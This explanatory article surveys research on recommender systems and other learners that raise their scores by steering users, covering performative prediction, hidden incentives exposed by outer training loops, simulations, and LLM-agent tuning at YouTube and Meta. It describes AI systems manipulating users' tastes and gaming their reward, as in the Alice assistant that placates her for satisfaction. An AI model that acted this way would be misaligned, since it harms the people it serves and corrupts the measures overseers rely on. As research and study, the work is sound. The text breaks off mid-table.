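# Learning systems that make users more predictable or easier to satisfy

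## How a recommender can score better by changing its users

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show a person (posts, songs, news stories, products) and learns from the response. Its makers judge it by a score, such as the share of clicks it predicts correctly or the number of clicks it brings in. Usually the score rises because the system has become better at estimating what people like. It can also rise because people have changed in ways that make them easier to predict or please, even if the system is no better than before. Researchers have studied this second possibility mainly with theorems and simulated users, because platforms keep their data private and outsiders can observe only short periods (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*).

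The problem of predictions changing what they predict is much older than recommenders. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so turn out wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea from Morgenstern to machine learning. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves wrong, since drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it.

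### The feedback loop

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommender's code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens when a user opens the main timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a final step mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

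The ranking rests on a short formula, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, take from the code of March 2023:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will react in way k, and wₖ is the weight X gave that reaction: 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like. A post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 4% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like would get 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.36 from those three terms. X cut the reply weight to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026 but kept the weighted sum. Outsiders can't see much more than this. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not release.

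The platform then logs the user's response and retrains its models on the log, so people's choices train the system that influences their next choices. Barlacchi and colleagues simulate this feedback loop. Each simulated user picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently, and they retrain the recommender at the end of each period.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, model the user with two equations. One gives her response as a function of her present state and the item shown, and the other gives her next state as a function of the same two things. Separating them helps because feedback can occur even when her state doesn't change. A user with fixed tastes can still only click on what she sees, so her log fills with items the system chose to show, and the next version of the system learns from that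 log.

### Learning and steering

A hypothetical user opens an app once a day and picks sport or music at random, each with probability one half, so no forecast of her choice can be right more than half the time. If several weeks with sport at the top of the screen lead her to pick sport nine days in ten, a system that forecasts "sport" every day goes from being right 50% of the time to 90%, with no improvement in its forecasting rule.

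A second user also splits her choices evenly, but she picks sport in the mornings and music in the evenings. A system that discovers this pattern raises its accuracy from 50% to nearly 100% without changing her. Someone who saw only the two accuracy curves could not tell which user had changed.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second user's case learning and the first user's case steering, and they separate the two with an identity. Let φ be the model in use now, θ a candidate to replace it, and D(φ) and D(θ) the data that users generate under each. Risk means average error. The error that θ will make once it is in use is then

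Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right measures how well θ fits people as they are today. The bracket measures how much the error changes because θ changes the people. For the sport-and-music user, let φ be a neutral system and θ the one that puts sport on top and always forecasts sport. The first term is 0.5 and the bracket is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the total is 0.1 and the whole gain comes from steering. *Performative Power* (2022) concludes that a firm that minimises the total will have an error after deployment no higher than if it only fits current data, because it can also move the population towards more predictable behaviour.

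Retraining would not reveal the steering. If a new model were trained on the log of the user who now picks sport nine days in ten, its best forecast would still be sport. If the system had started by pushing music and she had responded in the same way, the log would show an equally strong preference for music. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable when it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, and they compare such stable points to echo chambers.

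### Predictable, satisfied, alike

Writing on this subject often conflates three ways users can change. They can become more predictable, meaning the best available forecast of their behaviour is right more often. They can become easier to satisfy, meaning they click more often on the items on offer or rate them higher. Or they can become more alike.

A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but not at all satisfied. Predictability and engagement can even move in opposite directions. If a user goes from clicking on one item in ten, at random, to clicking on one in two, her engagement rises fivefold, while the accuracy of the best forecast drops from 90% (always forecast "no click") to 50%. A theorem about systems that maximise accuracy therefore doesn't automatically apply to systems that maximise clicks.

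*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes might be easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for some tastes, and a strong preference yields more engagement than a weak one. In the paper's model, an item's value to a user is the product of her preference vector and the item's vector, so doubling the strength of her preference doubles the item's value to her.

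A user can be satisfied with an outcome that differs from what they originally wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises that more than nagging her does. Alice ends up eating badly and really is content, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request.

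Users' choices can also grow to overlap more than their tastes warrant, even if those tastes never change. This is called homogenization. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulate users whose favourite genres stay fixed. An item is worth its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite, but users have only rough estimates of both, so they also rely on recommendation signals such as how many others have chosen the item. For example, with invented numbers, a niche item of quality 3 that exactly matches a user's taste is worth 3 to her, and a blockbuster of quality 5 that lies 3 units away is worth 2. If the blockbuster's popularity leads her to guess its quality at 7, she will expect a value of 4 and choose it, as will many others with quite different favourites.

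How predictable users are is also separate from how similar they are to each other. A user who always picks sport and one who always picks music are both perfectly predictable, yet they never pick the same thing. Two users who each toss a coin to choose between sport and music have the same habits, but nobody can reliably predict what either will pick.

### Changes in the data that the system itself causes

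Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) supplied much of the vocabulary for these effects in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's incoming data caused by the learner's own outputs. They contrast this with a crash-prediction program that was trained only on summer data and then encounters snowy roads, a shift the program did not cause.

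The shift can take two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of users who arrive changes. This mix is written P(x), where x is the user. Krueger and colleagues mention a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Suppose a system forecasts half its visitors correctly 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, for an average of 75%. If everyone in the harder half leaves, the average rises to 90%, even though no individual has changed.

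Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), how a given user responds, where y is the response. One example is the user who drifted from an even split to sport on nine days in ten. Krueger and colleagues cite the illusory truth effect as evidence that exposure alone can do something like this. Psychologists have found that people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have already seen it. Krueger and colleagues presume that this leads to greater interest in similar stories.

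Such shifts are not bad in themselves. When a collision warning system works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen, so the system has changed its own data and made its own forecast wrong. A naive count of correct predictions would even treat each success as a false alarm. Krueger and colleagues argue that the goal makes the difference, since the warning system's designers wanted fewer crashes, whereas a news recommender that changes its readers has changed the task of predicting their interests instead of solving it.

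A particular change of taste is harder to judge than these two examples suggest. People also change their minds because of good arguments, and few would want a system that prevented this. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use one yardstick, the natural preference shift, which is how users' tastes would change without the recommender's steering. They approximate it by showing users random items.

### Horizons and incentives

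Whether a learning system learns to score better by changing its users depends partly on how far ahead its training looks. A myopic learner is trained to increase only its immediate reward or accuracy, while a long-horizon learner is trained to increase its total reward over many future steps. Long-horizon training usually uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase the rewards that follow from it.

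A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a numerical example. At each step, a system can either expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. A myopic learner considers only the immediate −100, so it leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, however, exposure yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total exposes him every time. These totals don't show whether exposing him is wrong. The paper points out that the influence could seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. A child might, for instance, hate the first piano lesson and love the later ones.

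Researchers disagree about how common long-horizon recommenders are. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described them as a growing trend, with work at YouTube and Meta that had improved real products. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues still considered reinforcement learning largely experimental in this field and not widely deployed. X's published formula looks closer to myopic, because it scores each post by the reactions predicted for that post. But if a company's staff keep whichever weights lead to more use months later, the company and its software together have a longer horizon than the formula alone.

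Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" without implying anything about intentions. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* to a learner if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed. Machine-learning developers rely on keeping one such incentive hidden. A model would score better on its final test by memorising the answers, so they withhold the test during training.

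In the system with easy and hard visitors, there is an incentive to drive the hard ones away, since accuracy would rise from 75% to 90%. A myopic learner, whose training takes no account of who comes back tomorrow, may never act on this incentive, in which case the incentive is hidden. Engineers may reveal it by adding an outer loop, a second optimisation process that selects or tunes learners by their results, and Krueger and colleagues ran experiments on this. Even then the learner may not drive hard visitors away, because working out which items repel which visitors is too difficult or because another way of raising the score works better. The absence of the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. The behaviour can also occur by accident when the incentive is hidden, since a learner with no revealed incentive to change people's tastes has no incentive to preserve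 them either.

There are three competing views of this research. The first is that learners will exploit their influence on users wherever training reveals an incentive to do so. The second is that the feedback loop narrows what users choose even without such an incentive. The third, a sceptical view, is that the results follow from the rules researchers used to build their simulated users.

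## Prediction systems that exploit their influence once an outer training loop is added

Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer training loop can be enough to turn a hidden incentive into a revealed one. They started with learners that behaved myopically and, without changing the measure of success, added a loop that repeatedly replaced the worse-scoring learners with copies of the better-scoring ones. In their simplest tests, many learners then took actions that lowered their score on the current step but made the next step easier. This is the clearest evidence that learners will exploit their influence on users, although much of it comes from toy problems with no users in them.

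*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier version of the work by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, appeared at a workshop on machine-learning safety, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as fourth author. A notice on Talks.cam (2019), a listing of talks in Cambridge, explains the idea with a program that predicts when someone will want coffee. The program learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning. When they try to sleep in, it wakes them up, which makes its forecast come true even though its task is only to predict.

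### Training by selection

The outer loop in most of these experiments is population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains many learners side by side. Each learner first trains in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, known as the interval. The outer loop then does three things:

1. It scores every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%.
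3. It randomly perturbs every learner's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the learner's parameters.

The learners then train for another interval, and the process repeats. With 100 learners and an interval of ten steps, the outer loop overwrites 20 learners each time.

Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training gives the outer loop more control than most automated tuning methods do. Those methods choose only the settings, whereas population-based training also copies the parameters, so it selects directly for what a learner has learned. It also makes these selections many times within a single training run.

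In their toy problems, the outer loop scores each learner only on the last step of the interval, using the same loss or reward as ordinary training. This still favors learners that act to improve their later results, even without an explicit reward for doing so, because a learner's score on the last step depends partly on what it did on the step before.

Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that any learner should exploit the incentive once training reveals it, so that good behaviour could not be explained by a lack of ability. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. A learner passes if it behaves as though the incentive were absent.

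### A forecaster that can make its own task easier

In the supervised-learning test, the learner receives no input and forecasts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. The number y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while y₁ has mean 0 and variance σ² when a hidden switch is on and is exactly 0 when it is off. The learner's loss is its squared error. Both means are 0 whether the switch is on or off, so the best forecast for the current step is always 0 for both numbers.

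However, a forecast above 0.5 for y₂ turns the switch off for the next step, and any other forecast turns it on. The learner can therefore accept more error now to reduce its error on the next step. If it forecasts f for y₂, its expected squared error on y₂ is 1 + f², so moving f from 0 to just over 0.5 raises that error by about 0.25. Turning the switch off removes the variance of y₁ on the next step, which lowers the expected error there by σ².

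For a learner that repeats the same forecasts at every step, the expected total error per step is

- 1 + σ² if it forecasts 0 for both numbers,
- about 1.25 if it forecasts just over 0.5 for y₂.

Exploiting the switch lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² were 1, the error would fall from 2 to 1.25. Krueger and colleagues do not state the value they used. A learner that gave the next step's error a weight γ, between 0 and 1, would gain if γσ² exceeded 0.25. A fully myopic learner has γ = 0, so it never gains.

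Ordinary training here is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. For y₂ that direction is, on average, always towards 0, and the calculation does not include the switch. Learners trained this way passed the test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, learners often failed by forecasting more than 0.5 for y₂.

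An example with σ² = 1 shows how selection can outpace gradient descent. Suppose a few learners start with a forecast of 0.6 for y₂. On the last step of the interval, their expected error is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, while a learner that forecasts 0 has an expected error of 2. Gradient descent pulls the 0.6 towards 0, but at a learning rate of 0.01, the lowest starting value in these experiments, it needs about nine steps to bring the forecast down to 0.5. If the outer loop selects every five steps, it copies the exploiting learners before gradient descent corrects them.

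### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The reinforcement-learning test adapts this game so that a single learner plays against its own previous choice. Krueger and colleagues set the rewards as follows.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
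|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting gives a reward 1/2 higher than cooperating does. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should therefore always defect. But cooperating moves the learner to the lower row for the next step, where both rewards are higher by 1, which more than makes up for the 1/2 lost. The average reward per step is −1/2 for a learner that always defects, −1/4 for one that alternates, and 0 for one that always cooperates.

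Cooperating is the failure here, though the name suggests otherwise. It represents a recommender showing a user something she will skip today because that makes her click more tomorrow.

The learner has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and it does not observe its previous choice. It trains with REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when reward follows it. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so only the reward from the same step counts. On its own, the learner almost always learned to defect.

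Population-based training led learners to cooperate, but only when the population was large enough and the interval between outer-loop steps was short enough. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for selection to copy. A shorter interval lets the outer loop act more often and gives ordinary training less time to push learners back towards defection.

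### Selection after a single step

With an interval of two or more steps, selection favours cooperation because, by the last step, a steady defector is in the upper row and earns −1/2, while a steady cooperator earns 0. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation even at an interval of one. This is surprising because the outer loop then selects after every step, and a learner that has just switched to defecting earns 1/2, the highest reward in the table.

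They explain it with an example of five learners that all cooperate until one of them switches. The example leaves out ordinary training, so only selection can change a learner's behaviour. Each learner plays its own game, and when the outer loop overwrites a learner, the new copy continues the game from where the old one left off. The table below shows each learner's choice and reward until the example settles.

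| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies one defector over the other |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over learner 1 again |
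| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | learner 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over learner 2 again |
| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | none |

Krueger and colleagues stop after step 2 and write that the cycle repeats, but by their own reward table it doesn't quite. From step 3, both defectors are affected by their own earlier defection, and selection removes them. This strengthens the paper's case, since defection dies out instead of persisting in two learners out of five.

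This happens because a defector earns 1/2 only on its first step in a game previously played by a cooperator, and −1/2 on every later step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so even a single step's reward reflects the learner's past. Krueger and colleagues call this exploiting a correlation rather than optimising over a longer period.

In this example, selection with an interval of one can preserve cooperation that is already common, but it can't start cooperation among pure defectors. If all five learners defect and one switches to cooperating, that learner earns −1 while the others earn −1/2, so selection immediately overwrites it. In the actual experiments, the learners began with randomly drawn probabilities of defecting, so there was already some cooperation.

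To isolate the effect of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a REINFORCE outer loop that maximised the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. This is expected, because the total over a one-step interval is just the immediate reward.

### Failure without an outer loop

The other control experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again set the discount factor to 0, so each estimate was the average reward that had followed the action so far. The learner chose at random one time in ten.

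If the learner's previous choice were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would correctly defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous choice. When it favours cooperation, it cooperates 95% of the time, since half of its random choices are also cooperative. Most of its cooperation therefore follows earlier cooperation and earns 0. When it favours defection, most of its defections follow earlier ones and earn −1/2. The averages therefore mix the effect of each action with the effect of the choice that usually precedes it.

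In 10 of 30 runs the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, and its reward estimates for both actions were about −0.07. In the other runs it always favoured defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. These last two figures are close to what the reward table implies. A learner that defects 95% of the time should average 0.95 × (−1/2) + 0.05 × 1/2 = −0.45 from defecting and 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 0 = −0.95 from cooperating.

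The cooperating runs never quite settle. While the learner favours cooperation, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner starts to defect, repeatedly earns −1/2, and lowers the estimate again. This pattern is consistent with a theorem by Bell and colleagues (2021), which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises. The theorem shows that when rewards depend on the learner's policy, value-based learners such as Q-learning can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if it still looks best by the estimates one gets from following it. Steady cooperation is not ratifiable, because a learner that cooperated 95% of the time would eventually estimate defection at about 0.45 and cooperation at about −0.05.

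To produce these failures, Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and initially set its previous choice to cooperation. Without this setup, the learner always learned to defect. Some runs kept cooperating for 50,000 steps, though nobody has proved that they would do so indefinitely. The result is best read as a counterexample showing that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. It provides little evidence about how often Q-learning would go wrong in practice.

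### Simulated news readers

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulation with users in it. There are ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty, which governs how often users of that type visit, and an interest in each type of article. At every step one user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Two rules then change the user's type, where x is the type of the user who arrived and a is the type of article at the top:

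- Loyalty of x: add 0.03 × (interest of x in a)
- Interest of x in a: add 0.003, then rescale all of x's interests so that the vector they form has length 1

The loyalty rule produces covariate shift, because user types that see articles they like come to make up more of the traffic. The interest rule produces concept shift, because it always raises interest in the top article and the rescaling lowers interest in everything else.

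A hypothetical type of reader has an interest of 0.8 in sport, 0.6 in music and 0 in the rest. Showing these readers a sport article at the top adds 0.024 to loyalty, while a music article there adds 0.018. After about 100 sport articles, their interest in sport would rise to about 0.89 and their interest in music would fall to about 0.47, even though they had seen nothing to put them off music.

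Under these rules, the article at the top affects later clicks and visits but not the current click, which depends only on the user's existing interests. Training a recommender only to predict the current click therefore does not favor one kind of influence over another.

The recommender is a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, that learns to predict which article each type of user will click. It chooses the top article by sampling from its predicted probabilities. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 such networks at a time, each with its own copy of the same starting population of users. In the runs with population-based training, the outer loop copied the most accurate networks over the least accurate every ten steps, without perturbing any settings. They ran 20 trials, using matching random seeds for the runs with and without the outer loop.

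With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The mix of users and the users' interests both changed faster, and the interests also moved further. In a typical run, one type of user made up nearly all the traffic after a few hundred steps.

The shift in this simulation occurs even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues stress that it happens "by construction", because they wrote the rules that way, and they call the environment extremely crude. They set out to show that an outer loop can increase the speed and extent of the shift. They found the same pattern for other parameter values as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and the rate for loyalty was higher than the rate for interests.

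Better forecasting alone could explain much of this more simply. An outer loop that copies the best networks speeds up ordinary learning. An accurate network tends to put a user's favourite kind of article on top, which under these rules strengthens both that preference and the user's loyalty, so users would shift more as forecasts improved.

To account for any head start in forecasting that the outer loop provides, Krueger and colleagues compared networks with equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with less shift than ordinary training at accuracies below 60%, and with more shift only above 60%. They infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals. Matching accuracy helps, but it doesn't settle the matter, because accuracy is itself partly a result of the shift. Prediction is easier when nearly all of a network's visitors belong to one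 type, so two networks with the same accuracy may differ in how well they forecast and in how far their users have changed.

The printed equations also can't fully describe the simulation. They turn interests into click probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the interest. When ten interests form a vector of length 1, the most likely article can have a click probability of at most about 24%. No forecaster could be right more often than that, yet the reported accuracies go above 60%. Presumably the program made users' choices more predictable than the equations do, or measured accuracy in some other way. The direction of the results may well hold, but nobody could reproduce the figures from the equations alone.

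### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They train several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and rotate the learners through the copies in a fixed order, after every step in these experiments. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. Any benefit from a learner's changes to an environment therefore goes to another learner.

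In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the extra 1 goes to whichever learner comes next. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so cooperating hurts a learner's ranking by lowering its own score and raising a competitor's.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also stopped the Q-learning failures in every run. It was less effective with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not fully explain this. Chance may play a part, since each selection replaces only two learners in a population of ten.

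Context swapping failed in the news simulation. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift, and without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues had doubted that it would suit this environment because the 20 populations start out the same but drift apart, so a forecast that is right for one may be wrong for the next.

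This is a serious limitation, because a real platform would face the same problem. It would have to divide its users into groups that don't influence each other, then keep moving models between groups whose tastes differ more and more. Context swapping is one of several methods researchers have proposed to remove the incentive. Its success in the unit tests depended heavily on the copies being interchangeable.

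### Outer loops on working platforms

Krueger and colleagues posted the paper in September 2020 and have not posted a revision. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has written code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the news simulation. Large platforms have since begun using outer loops that tune recommenders automatically.

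Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe one at YouTube. A ranking model trains on a substitute reward, which the system computes from what users do during a session. Above it, software agents that run on Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the training method, the network's structure and the reward itself. If Φ is a configuration of all these, θ*(Φ) the model that results from training under it, and M the business results with live users, the outer loop looks for

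Φ* = argmax M(θ*(Φ))

that is, the configuration whose trained model gets the best results, within limits such as training cost. One agent generates candidates and screens them on logged data. Another chooses which of them to try in live experiments on real traffic. The results go into a shared journal, which both agents draw on for their next decisions. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final measurements.

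The percentage gains are small but apply to a huge audience. A new reward formula raised an unnamed YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the relevant part of the site by 0.17%. Adjusting four settings in the reward raised the same metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%. That adjustment is the most relevant to hidden incentives because the agents made it using only live results, with no score from logged data.

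YouTube's outer loop has the features that mattered in the unit tests. It changes the learner, waits for delayed results from people who have been using the changed system, and keeps the changes that score well. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, M adds learning and steering together. Wang and colleagues report no test that separates the two, so their gains show that the outer loop works, but not whether it works through learning or steering.

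Selection is probably weaker here than in the unit tests. One reason is that the agents choose configurations, each of which must then train a model, whereas population-based training copies the trained parameters themselves. Another is that the agents run about 100 experiments a week, and the effects are small compared with the noise. For one change of training method, the estimated gain was 0.06%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. *RecHarness* (2026), which lists several other systems of this kind, argues that language models left to choose their own direction waste many of these costly and noisy trials.

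But the agents don't depend on chance variation the way population-based training does. One agent at YouTube searches user logs for signals that correlate with long viewing and writes new reward formulas from what it finds. Such a search could arrive at a reward that favours changing users, and it wouldn't need large populations or thousands of rounds of selection.

Meta's version works faster and on a narrower set of choices. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that reconfigures a live video recommender every three days. The agent decides how many candidate videos each of several sources may supply, within a fixed budget, and keeps a record of its last three cycles. Its first proposal slightly raised watch time, and its second went too far and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, an A/B experiment, which randomly assigned users to the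 old or new configuration, showed 0.16% more viewing sessions and 0.15% more watch time under the new one. New users with little recorded history had 0.23% more sessions.

Users' tastes are unlikely to change much in three days, so a slow effect on them would hardly show up in the cycle that caused it. But users carry the effects of one configuration into the next. When no A/B experiment is available, the agent compares the days before a change with the days after, so it can attribute an earlier configuration's effects to the current one. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner earns its highest reward by defecting just after it has cooperated. A configuration that used up users' goodwill could likewise look good for a cycle or two.

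Neither Azhar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report whether any users' tastes changed. An A/B experiment could test this by giving both groups the same unpersonalised recommendations for a while at the end. If the group from the winning configuration still clicked more, the configuration would have changed its users.

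## Recommenders trained for long-term reward that shift tastes

A recommender can learn to change its users without an outer loop if its training rewards it for what they do later. Suppose a system can show a user one of two items at each step. Item A gets 0.6 clicks on average every time. Item B gets only 0.4 the first time, but it changes the user and gets 0.8 from then on. A myopic learner counts only the next click, so it never chooses B for a user who hasn't changed yet.

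A long-horizon learner usually multiplies clicks k steps ahead by γᵏ before adding them up, where γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. The totals are then

- 0.6 / (1 − γ) for showing A at every step,
- 0.4 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ) for showing B at every step.

Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 + 0.4γ for B, so B's total is higher when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the totals are 60 for A and 79.6 for B. More generally, if changing a user loses c clicks now and gains g clicks at every later step, it increases the discounted total whenever γ is greater than c / (c + g). With γ = 0.99, a gain of just over 0.01 clicks per step makes up for losing a whole click at the start.

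This arithmetic shows only that the incentive exists. To act on it, a learner would have to show B to enough users, and follow them for long enough, to find out what B does.

### Russell's statement of the worry

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought this worry to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage. Russell writes that social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. "The solution," he argues, "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to present items the user likes. A system can feed predictable users items they are likely to click on, which brings in more revenue. He adds that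 people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

In his Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell said this had already happened. The New Statesman (2021) quotes him as saying that the algorithms learned to modify the user's mind to maximise their own reward. In a later written statement to the US Senate, he listed it among the risks from existing AI systems.

Russell's argument has a gap. He defines click-through in terms of the items on the screen now, and a learner that maximises only clicks on those items would choose item A. His conclusion requires either that the system also trains on later clicks or that an outer loop selects for them. It also requires that predictable users click, which doesn't necessarily follow.

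The forum poster called Russell's claim bold and surprising and asked what evidence supported it. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell himself, wrote that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The simulations below test only whether a long-horizon learner finds the strategy in a world where it works.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

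Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, supply the missing premise about long-term reward. They describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard way to set out a problem for reinforcement learning. It has five parts:

- the state, which is what the system has on record, such as the user's recent clicks in each category
- the actions, each of which is an item or a set of items to recommend
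- the reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise
- the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action
- the discount factor γ

They then draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, a map of what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that can vary. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the second depends on the first. A dashed arrow into a square marks information that the system has when it decides. If a path of arrows leads from a square through a circle to a diamond, the system could influence what the circle stands for in order to affect its reward. This is called an instrumental control incentive.

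A diagram with only click records, recommendations and rewards would leave something out. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet the politically interested student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the user's hidden interests. These affect the next click record, and recommendations can in turn affect them. This creates two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

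- recommendation → next click record → reward for this step
- recommendation → interests at the next step → click record after that → reward for the next step

Designers want the path that runs only through click records, because there the system earns its reward by recommending things the user clicks on. The path through the user's interests gives the system an instrumental control incentive over those interests. That path reaches only later rewards, so a learner trained solely on the current step's reward doesn't have it. The two-item example gives the same result for γ = 0.

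Kasirzadeh and Evans call the behaviour user tampering. It is *learnable* if the system can influence the user's interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. The system *exploits* it when, in at least one state, its policy (its rule for choosing what to recommend) differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect the user's interests. These terms correspond roughly to Krueger and colleagues' distinction between an incentive that is revealed and one that the learner pursues.

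The definition of exploitation is broad enough to include a myopic learner that did nothing to shift its users' tastes. If those users have already drifted, the learner will predict different clicks from the same record and may therefore recommend something different, without having sacrificed anything to cause the drift. Stronger evidence would be a system that repeatedly recommends items it has learned users rarely click on, followed by a payoff.

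### Thirty political articles

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans produced this pattern. A recommender offers a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five types of user, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
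| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

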